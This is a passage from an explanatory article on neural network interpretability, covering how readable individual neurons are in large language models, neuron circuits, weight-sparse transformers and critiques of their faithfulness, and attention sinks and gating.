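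Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Many recent models have gated neurons, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the estimate counts the two poles separately. Counting whole neurons would give a less favourable figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs may differ.

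The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, but also responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these neurons have one job or several is partly a matter of definition. Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the text before each activation, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures.

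We can't treat the rise from 1.7% to 90% as an effect of size, because the larger models of 2026 also have different architectures from those of 2023, and researchers used different tools and standards to judge them. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which suggests that neurons stay readable in very large models. To learn whether they become more readable with size, we would need to run the same test on small and large models of one family.

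### Testing the neuron as a unit

Goodfire's companion paper looked more closely at one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues considered three ways neurons could have turned out to be a poor unit of analysis. Meaningful computations might belong only to groups of neurons or directions in activation space. Each neuron might fire strongly on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

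To test the first possibility, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of its activity the model needs. The model is a mixture of experts, and the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. They kept the 320 strongest and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description that covers only these extremes can therefore be useful.

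For the second, they traced the small circuit around a neuron on different inputs, recording which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped similar circuits into "modes". A neuron that responds to texts with different meanings still has a single mode if the model uses it the same way each time. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron mainly for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but where a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough to describe.

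For the third, besides the prediction tests described earlier, AI agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is harder than recognizing familiar examples because the agent has to work out what the neuron responds to most. But a description can be right about a neuron's strongest trigger and still leave out its other uses.

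Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, focused on what neurons write to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Many neurons could still fire on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel. It would probably count as polysemantic in a test based on inputs, but not in one based on outputs.

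Neurons' outputs are bound to look simpler to some extent, because each neuron writes a fixed vector and can change only its strength and sign. But that vector could have combined several unrelated concepts, and judging by the 1% figure, it rarely does. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes neurons easier to compare between layers, and the researchers have begun to try them out in safety work.

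### Circuits made of neurons

Even readable neurons would be an impractical way to explain a behaviour if every behaviour involved a large part of the network. Arora and colleagues tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each sentence, such as "The parents", with a counterpart, such as "The parent", and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs to choose the important neurons for each of four sentence patterns, and another 40 to test the choice.

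They kept the chosen neurons and set the others to their average activations. If m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole preference. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, to check that no other neurons could do the same job. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two separate units.

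Earlier researchers had found neuron circuits much larger than those made of autoencoder features. One of the two reasons Arora and colleagues identify is that many had treated the output of the feedforward layer as neurons, after the matrix B has mixed the activations together. Unlike that output, the activations before B have a privileged basis, and using them made circuits about 100 times smaller.

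The other reason was the method for choosing neurons. A common method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by changing its activation in several small steps, and the result can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the given input. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the estimated effect of that change on the output. They used this approximation only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features.

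In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. Neurons also have a practical advantage over autoencoder features, because an autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly, so a circuit made from its features leaves part of the computation unexplained.

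These results suggest that researchers can sometimes trace a computation through neurons without first replacing them with learned features. They provide little evidence about the effect of network size, because a circuit for one grammatical choice covers only a tiny part of what a model does.

### Is there less superposition in neurons than in the residual stream?

The findings fit a more limited version of the theory of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that transformers compress features in the residual stream but mostly not in their feedforward neurons. The need for compression is much greater in the stream. If the neurons used superposition too, interference would build up throughout the model, and the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites results from a method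 that splits a model's weights into subcomponents, in which the feedforward layers had fewer active subcomponents than there are neurons.

This argument concerns models at or near full capacity. A network with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything, so the same theory would predict even less superposition there. Readable neurons in a large model could therefore mean either that models don't use superposition in those layers or that this particular model had enough neurons to avoid it.

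### Which texts should count?

Tests on ordinary text may make neurons look more predictable than they are in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people hope to use interpretability to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen before. The post therefore proposes testing Goodfire's methods on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should at least help us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

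The toy theory also predicts the most mixing for rare inputs. If a neuron has one common use and another that appears once in a billion tokens, a test on a random sample will nearly always miss the second. Missing it would barely change average accuracy but might matter a great deal to someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

According to a newsroomamerica.com report (2026), other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could have a correct short description of most neurons and still be able to explain almost nothing about how they work together.

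### Larger models need more neurons per token

inneratom-ai measured how much there is to put together, using Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Of the 23 models in the study, 17 were dense and six were mixtures of experts. The pattern already described for Gemma 3 held in all four families of dense models: larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Smallest to largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
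|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The total number of neurons rises from about 37,000 in the smallest model to 1.3 million in the largest, while the share needed falls only to 21.5%. The share would have had to fall to about 1% for the number needed to stay the same. The number needed still grows more slowly than model size, since the largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

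The limit on loss may exaggerate the increase. Larger models usually have lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller for them in absolute terms. If a small model had a loss of 3 and a large one had a loss of 2, their losses could rise by at most 0.087 and 0.058, respectively. The larger model would have to stay closer to its original predictions, which probably takes more neurons.

The counts also depend on how researchers choose the neurons. Goodfire's 7.8% excluded the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculated that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of keeping a fixed number in each layer, reduced this to 12% at the same loss. A better ranking might reduce it further, so the counts in the table are upper limits on what the models need.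 The study also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens.

Arora and colleagues' count of 200 neurons is much smaller mainly because they asked a different question. They studied the choice between "is" and "are", which depends on one distinction, and they set the other neurons to their averages, which preserves much of those neurons' usual contribution. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict every kind of token almost as well as before. A model can therefore have a small circuit for one behaviour even if hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to an ordinary prediction.

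### Cleaner parts, more to read

Suppose a small network has one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for sports cars, red cars and cars seen from the front. Each of these neurons in the larger network responds to something more specific, so we can predict more accurately when it will fire. But a picture of a red sports car from the front activates three neurons instead of one. The share of active neurons may still fall, because the larger network also has many new neurons for things that aren't in the picture.

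This may be why single neurons seem to matter less in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron that responds to French, predictions of French text suffered much less in their largest model than in their smallest. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was still readable even though it was spread out.

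Even if neurons become easier to read as networks grow, an explanation of the whole network may contain more mistakes. If 95% of our descriptions were correct in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 99% in the largest, then for one token we would have about 700 wrong descriptions among the 14,000 neurons in the small model and about 2,900 among the 286,000 in the large one. We would also have to understand how the neurons affect one another, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

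AI agents can do much of this reading. DeepTech深科技 reports that Goodfire's agents have examined as many as 100,000 graphs that trace how neurons influence a model's output. If large networks mostly divide broad concepts into narrower ones, people might also be able to regroup the neurons and read "cars" as a single unit when the type of car doesn't matter. For this to work, a single label would have to predict the group's effect on the output about as well as the separate descriptions do. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate by labeling individual neurons, but the usefulness of grouped labels would need a separate test.

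## What does extra width do when the number of connections is held fixed?

In the dense models of the previous section, neurons and connections grew together. A larger model usually has more neurons, and each neuron has more connections because it reads from and writes to a wider residual stream. This makes it hard to tell whether the added neurons or the added connections affected legibility. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained help separate the two, because their matrices can grow while the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

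The feedforward layer from the first section has 2,048 neurons, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 2.1 million weights. If we make both the layer and the stream four times as wide but still allow only 2.1 million nonzero weights, the layer has 33.6 million weights, of which only 1 in 16 can be nonzero. Each neuron then has an average of 256 connections instead of 1,024, and each number in the stream has an average of 1,024 instead of 4,096.

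Fewer connections should make a computation easier to trace. In a dense network, superposition can produce "interference weights", which link unrelated features only because the features overlap. Setting most weights to zero is a simple way to prevent these links, according to a forum post by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

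### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code generated by other OpenAI models. At each training step, the optimiser updates every weight, including the zeros, and the training procedure then removes all but the largest. A removed connection can therefore return if its update is larger than the weakest surviving weight.

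Training starts with a dense network. The number of weights allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, until about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero in the sparsest models. The learning rate (the size of the updates) has to rise as the number of nonzero weights falls, because the gradual reduction brought no benefit otherwise. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron ends up with a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in a dense network.

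Besides having sparse weights, these models keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. This improved the trade-off between ability and legibility somewhat, but much stricter limits on activations made it worse again. One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores each possible next token using only the current token. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

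### Searching for the smallest circuit

To find the smallest circuit for each of the 20 Python tasks, the researchers gave every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and kept the node only if its number was above zero. They then trained these numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

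The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Finding good settings for the search took 256 runs for each combination of model and task. The tuned search worked much better than choosing nodes by their estimated effect on the answer.

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between the sparse and dense models was similar whatever the target for the tasks. In the reverse test, removing a circuit and leaving everything else in place sharply reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by this measure.

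### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to follow completely. Each string in the task opens with a single token that combines a bracket and a quotation mark, either (" or ('. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and is positive for both kinds. Another tells the two kinds apart and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

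Many tokens later, the model has to close the string, and an attention head in a later layer retrieves the answer. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query, computed at the current token, by a key, computed at the earlier one. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects a quotation mark, and the query is a positive constant. The opening token therefore gets the highest score, regardless of what the string contains. The head then copies a third quantity, the value, which comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two marks. If aₜ is the share of attention on token t and vₜ is its value, the head's output is

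Σₜ aₜvₜ

Suppose the opening token receives 95% of the attention, its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and all other values are zero. The output is then +0.95 or −0.95, and its sign indicates which mark to use.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. So a fixed number reproduces most of the query's effect on the loss.

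The two neurons and two attention channels that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Some of the nodes respond to the same thing throughout the training data, but others have additional uses. Because 41 connections are few enough to inspect, the researchers are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The researchers are less optimistic about the other two circuits they studied, although they chose all three for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. One tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type back. This circuit's channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network. The other circuit, which counts nested lists,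 has 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217.

They could still use what they knew of the list circuit, which averages a signal for open brackets, to cause errors in the model. When they put unmatched open brackets in a code comment, the model closed a simple list as though it were nested.

### More sparsity and more room

Gao and colleagues varied sparsity and size separately. When they reduced the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size, its circuits became smaller but its loss rose. Increasing sparsity alone therefore makes a model easier to read but less capable.

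Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. It also made the nodes easier to reduce to on-or-off values, though this trend was noisy. Training on more data also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so better performance alone doesn't explain the smaller circuits in wider models.

They describe the extra width as giving the model more degrees of freedom. The wider model can place its nonzero weights in more ways, so it can represent everything the narrower one can and more. The rough estimate of this freedom given earlier was L log N bits, for L nonzero weights among N positions. More exactly, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible arrangements, N!/(L!(N − L)!). When N is much larger than L, this comes to about

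L·log₂(N/L) + 1.44L

Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits when there are 10 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits when there are 1 billion. Each tenfold increase in the number of possible positions adds roughly 3.3 million bits, so the freedom to choose where the connections go grows much more slowly than the matrices. Storing the weights' values at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits in both cases.

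This calculation shows that the wider model has more freedom, but that alone doesn't explain why its circuits are smaller, because the extra arrangements include more tangled solutions as well as more tidy ones. The most likely explanation is the limit on connections. If every matrix becomes ten times as wide and ten times as tall while the number of connections stays fixed, there are a hundred times as many positions, and the average unit has a tenth as many connections. A unit with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues note that the number of possible arrangements and the number of connections per unit change together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributes.

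### Splitting neurons without adding weights

One way to separate these effects is to give a network more neurons with fewer connections each, without letting training choose where the connections go. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this with small classifiers instead of language models.

The main task used logical formulas. Each formula contains several clauses, each with four inputs, and is true if all four inputs of at least one clause are true. No two clauses share an input. A neuron can detect when a clause is true with a weight of 1 on each of the clause's inputs and an offset of −3. After the ReLU, its activation is 1 if all four inputs are true and 0 otherwise.

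Suppose the same neuron also has a weight of 1 on each of the four inputs of a second clause. If two inputs from each clause are true, the sum is again 4 and the neuron fires, although neither clause is true. We can remove this error by splitting the neuron into two, each with the inputs of one clause. Together, the two neurons have the same eight incoming weights as the original.

In most of their experiments, Kong and colleagues trained an ordinary network until it had almost stopped improving. They then replaced each neuron with two or four copies and divided its inputs among them without overlap. The copies' outgoing weights increased the total number of weights, so the researchers removed the smallest weights in the network to restore the original total. Finally, they trained the split network and the original for equally long.

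With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting every neuron in two while keeping each clause's inputs together raised accuracy to 99.4%. Splitting the neurons but dividing their inputs at random raised it to 88.7%, about half the improvement.

Random splits help because they rarely leave two clauses sharing a neuron. Two clauses interfere in the way described above only if all eight of their inputs land in the same half of the split neuron. If each input is equally likely to go to either half, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. More generally, with k inputs per clause and α copies of each neuron, the expected number of interfering pairs falls by a factor of about α²ᵏ⁻¹.

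The four inputs of a single clause are much more likely to stay together, with a probability of 1 in 8, or 2 × (1/2)⁴, for each original neuron. The chance that at least one neuron keeps a given clause together is about 66% with eight original neurons and about 99% with 32. This may be why random splits did worse than informed ones in the small network, though a network can also combine several neurons to detect a clause.

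Both kinds of split beat the original networks at classifying four sets of images, and they did about equally well. Kong and colleagues tried to keep related inputs together by grouping those with similar weights, but they think this probably didn't recover the true features. The improvement over the original networks was largest in narrow networks, where many features share few neurons, and it shrank as the networks got wider. It shrank much less if the number of image classes grew at the same time.

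A control experiment shows that where the connections go matters as well as the number of neurons, even when the connections are placed at random. With the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, networks whose neurons had overlapping inputs generally did worse than networks whose neurons had separate inputs.

The evidence about legibility is less direct. Features gained capacity (how much of a dimension a feature has to itself), and neurons' weights became less alike. Both changes accompanied higher accuracy. In networks split by clause, the clauses also became easier to recover from the weights, but the researchers had given those networks the correct grouping. Nobody tested whether people could describe the new neurons in the image models.

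### Limiting activity instead of connections

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) also compared width with and without a constraint, but they limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained 35 small five-layer language models on simple children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and how many could be active on a token.

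In the legibility test, a language model described 100 neurons from a model, then used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from passages that don't. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
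| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model 32 times as wide raised the score by only about 0.1, and the two models' margins of error touch. Limiting how many neurons could be active in the wide model added another 0.2. The extra width was still useful, because it made up for the ability lost to the limit. When the number of neurons allowed to be active falls from 64 to 8, a layer needs only an estimated 2.3 times as many neurons to keep its loss the same. But unused neurons became a problem in the widest models, where 23% of neurons practically never fired with 16,384 per layer and 8 allowed to be active.

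These neurons can connect to every number in the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't directly test weight sparsity. Its results suggest that extra room makes neurons much more readable only when something pushes them to specialise.

### Do the small circuits belong to the model?

The 16-fold difference in circuit size is good evidence of legibility only if the model uses the circuits. As the first section described, Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives several reasons to doubt that it does, including a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori also traced how pruning can produce a misleading circuit.

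In one case, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes needed for this, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the nodes that supplied the head's values were strongly active only on names. Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the full model does.

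Another possible cause is the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model uses it. Suppose 50 nodes each add 1 unit in the direction of the correct answer, and the stream has a length of 100. After rescaling to length 1, the part pointing towards the answer is 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of those nodes and shrinks the stream to a length of 10, that part is still 0.5 after rescaling. The small circuit then looks sufficient, although it contains only a tenth of the nodes that produced the answer.

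To prevent this, Drori kept the full model's rescaling factors while pruning, and the circuits became much larger. On sentences unlike those used in the search, they behaved more like the full model in one sparse model but less like it in a smaller model, so this doesn't solve the whole problem.

The models in this replication had two layers and about a million nonzero weights, making them much smaller than most of Gao and colleagues' models. They were trained on simple stories instead of code. The advantage of sparse models also varied between tasks. On the task of deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

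If Drori had frozen removed nodes at their averages rather than at zero, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have had about 100 nodes instead of about 10. This surprised one commenter, who had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The commenter also found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour after pruning very clear.

Another comment suggested a stricter test. After the search has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary disables whichever combination of the other nodes makes the result worst. A circuit that works only because the removed nodes cancel one another should fail this test. The adversary has to use the same combination for a whole batch of examples, since otherwise it could exploit random noise and make faithful circuits fail too.

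Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet a demanding standard called causal scrubbing. A circuit must still work when we replace any irrelevant node's activation with one it had on some other text, not just with its average, and when we swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The circuits met the second requirement only for some tasks, and the first was much harder to meet than the test with averages. They argue that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because disturbing a network usually harms its performance. The nonsense task is a counterexample, at least for Drori's version of the search.

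Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found another problem in a sparse version of the language model GPT-2 Small that they trained. For each of four tasks, they selected nodes by ranking their estimated effect on the task. On two of the tasks, removing the selected nodes did almost no harm or even improved the answers. The model may have had other ways to do these tasks, or the ranking may have missed important nodes. About a third of the model's weights were nonzero, far more than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and the search method also differed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier reverse tests, but it shows that we can't assume every sparse model will pass them.

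### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed a single weight, left the rest of the network unchanged, and asked whether a short rule could predict where the removal would matter. They used ordinary text or code like that in the training data, rather than a chosen task.

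For each weight, they found the places where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model looked at these places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that says whether the weight should matter at a given token. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. The recovery is the share of the damage that this repaired:

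recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also tried the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule didn't apply, which should repair very little.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 90%. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.009, a recovery of 10%. The rule meets both thresholds, since the first recovery must be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. To pass, it must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover all of the lost performance without explaining anything.

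The researchers then tested each rule on text that hadn't been used to write it. In the strictest version of the test, the rule had to pass reliably on average over ten separate samples.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori's replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
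| Dense, from Drori's replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to samples of nonzero weights in the feedforward layers. The sparse models did better on every test. The gap grew as the tests became stricter, because many of the rules for dense models fitted only the text used to write them.

Part of the gap could arise because each weight in a sparse model does more, so removing one has a larger effect and its role is easier to measure. But the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights whose removal had similar effects on the loss. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strictest test.

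Some of the rules are very simple. One weight matters only at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, several of which handle numbers of different lengths. The method also found a weight in the string-closing circuit that makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while still inside a string. No rule that used only the current token could explain this weight, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could use up to eight previous tokens passed.

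Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights failed the strictest test. Some may have roles that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The rates also varied by as much as 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

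Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that zero weights need no explanation, so we understand the great majority of the parameters in a sparse model. The share of parameters we understand is not very informative, because adding more zero weights would raise it even if we understood none of the nonzero weights any better.

### Why sparse models cost so much

A wider network usually takes more compute even when the number of nonzero weights is held fixed. Much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that Gao and colleagues report comes from how computer chips work. Chips for AI are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its more general circuits. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form regular blocks, so it is usually faster to multiply all the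 zeros as well. Gao and colleagues found that the general circuits were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Extra width also increases the computation needed for training. Connections are free to form anywhere, so any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step, and the optimiser has to compute an update for every position. If we make the matrices ten times as wide and ten times as tall, there are 100 times as many updates to compute, even though the number of nonzero weights hasn't changed.

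Better software could make models of this kind more efficient, but Gao and colleagues believe they can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips. They don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. They mainly hope to train one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to learn general lessons from it.

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this limit still stood in November 2026. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models, with millions of units per layer instead of thousands, might fix this, but a little superposition may be useful enough that networks keep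 it at any width.

### Using sparse models to read dense ones

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

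Training penalises errors in the translation. It also runs mixed versions of the two models, in which one model does the first few layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model does the rest. Their output has to match the dense model's. This encourages the sparse model to do similar work to the dense model at each layer, not just reach the same answer.

The researchers then made changes in the sparse model and carried them over to the dense one. In one test, they changed the signal that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. The string had opened with a double mark, but the change made the dense model much more likely to close it with a single one. In another test, they changed a signal that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's answer moved in the right direction, but less strongly.

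These preliminary tests on two tasks in a four-layer model show that the dense model's activations contain the same information in a form that the bridge can find and change. The dense model could still process that information with a different or more complicated circuit.

Yan and colleagues started from a finished dense model instead and divided its weight matrices into sparse parts. They replaced a matrix W with the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

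W ≈ AB

This puts a new layer of units in the middle of what was a single step. Each unit reads from a limited set of inputs through A and writes to a limited set of outputs through B, so the method also adds units while limiting their connections. The researchers choose A and B to reproduce the matrix's output on a small amount of text.

They did this to all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. Small errors in each matrix accumulated, giving the model a loss of 3.90. They then adjusted the nonzero values without changing their positions, and the loss fell to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of the sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

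The limit on connections again mattered. Yan and colleagues also split one matrix into two dense ones that reproduced it exactly. This too added units in the middle, but the resulting circuits needed more connections to do the same tasks.

For now, this method loses much of the sparsity that made the string-closing circuit so easy to read. The units can also affect one another's contributions, so we can't always understand them separately. Yan and colleagues tried the method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but in their main test on that model they replaced only one matrix.

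## Why can an added gate or spare token clean up attention?

The weight-sparse models in the previous section restrict every part of the network. A designer can instead leave most of the network unchanged and add one small part for a job the network otherwise does awkwardly. The best-studied example is handling an attention head that has no useful information to add.

### Heads that have to attend somewhere

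The weights in an attention head's weighted average come from the softmax function. If sᵢⱼ is the score that the head gives to token j when working at token i, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that attends to open brackets has to put its weight somewhere even if the text contains no brackets. In most language models, that weight goes to the first token, which has a small value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer.

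Models depend on their sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount an earlier finding that a model reading a long stream of text breaks down once the first few tokens drop out of its memory. But sinks make it harder to tell from attention weights which tokens a head took information from, because almost half of the weight in this model is on a token that contributes very little.

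Suppose an attention head can see five tokens whose values are single numbers, 0 for the first token and 2 for each of the other four. If all the scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2 and the output is 1.6, even if the head has nothing useful to add. Training can reduce the output by raising the first token's score to 6. Since e⁶ is about 403, the first token then gets 403/407 of the weight, or 99%, and the output falls to about 0.02.

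An output gate gets the same result directly by multiplying the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.012, the output is again about 0.02, but the five attention weights are still equal and no token has to serve as a sink.

The other solution is to add a spare slot to the softmax, with a learned score b and a value fixed at zero:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

If b is 6 and the other scores are 0, the slot takes almost 99% of the weight and the output is about 0.02 once more. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn a value of b for each head. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) includes a proof that such a slot is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention by a gate:

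g = sigmoid(log Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) − b)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example, log 5 − 6 is about −4.4, which gives a gate of 0.012, as before. The main difference is what controls the gate. A spare slot adds only one number per head and uses the same scores that direct the head's attention, while a separate output gate can close even when some token has a high score.

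### More heads or a gate?

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), gated attention first appeared in *Quantizable Transformers* in 2023, as a way to let heads do nothing. Qiu and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale. Their gate is

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

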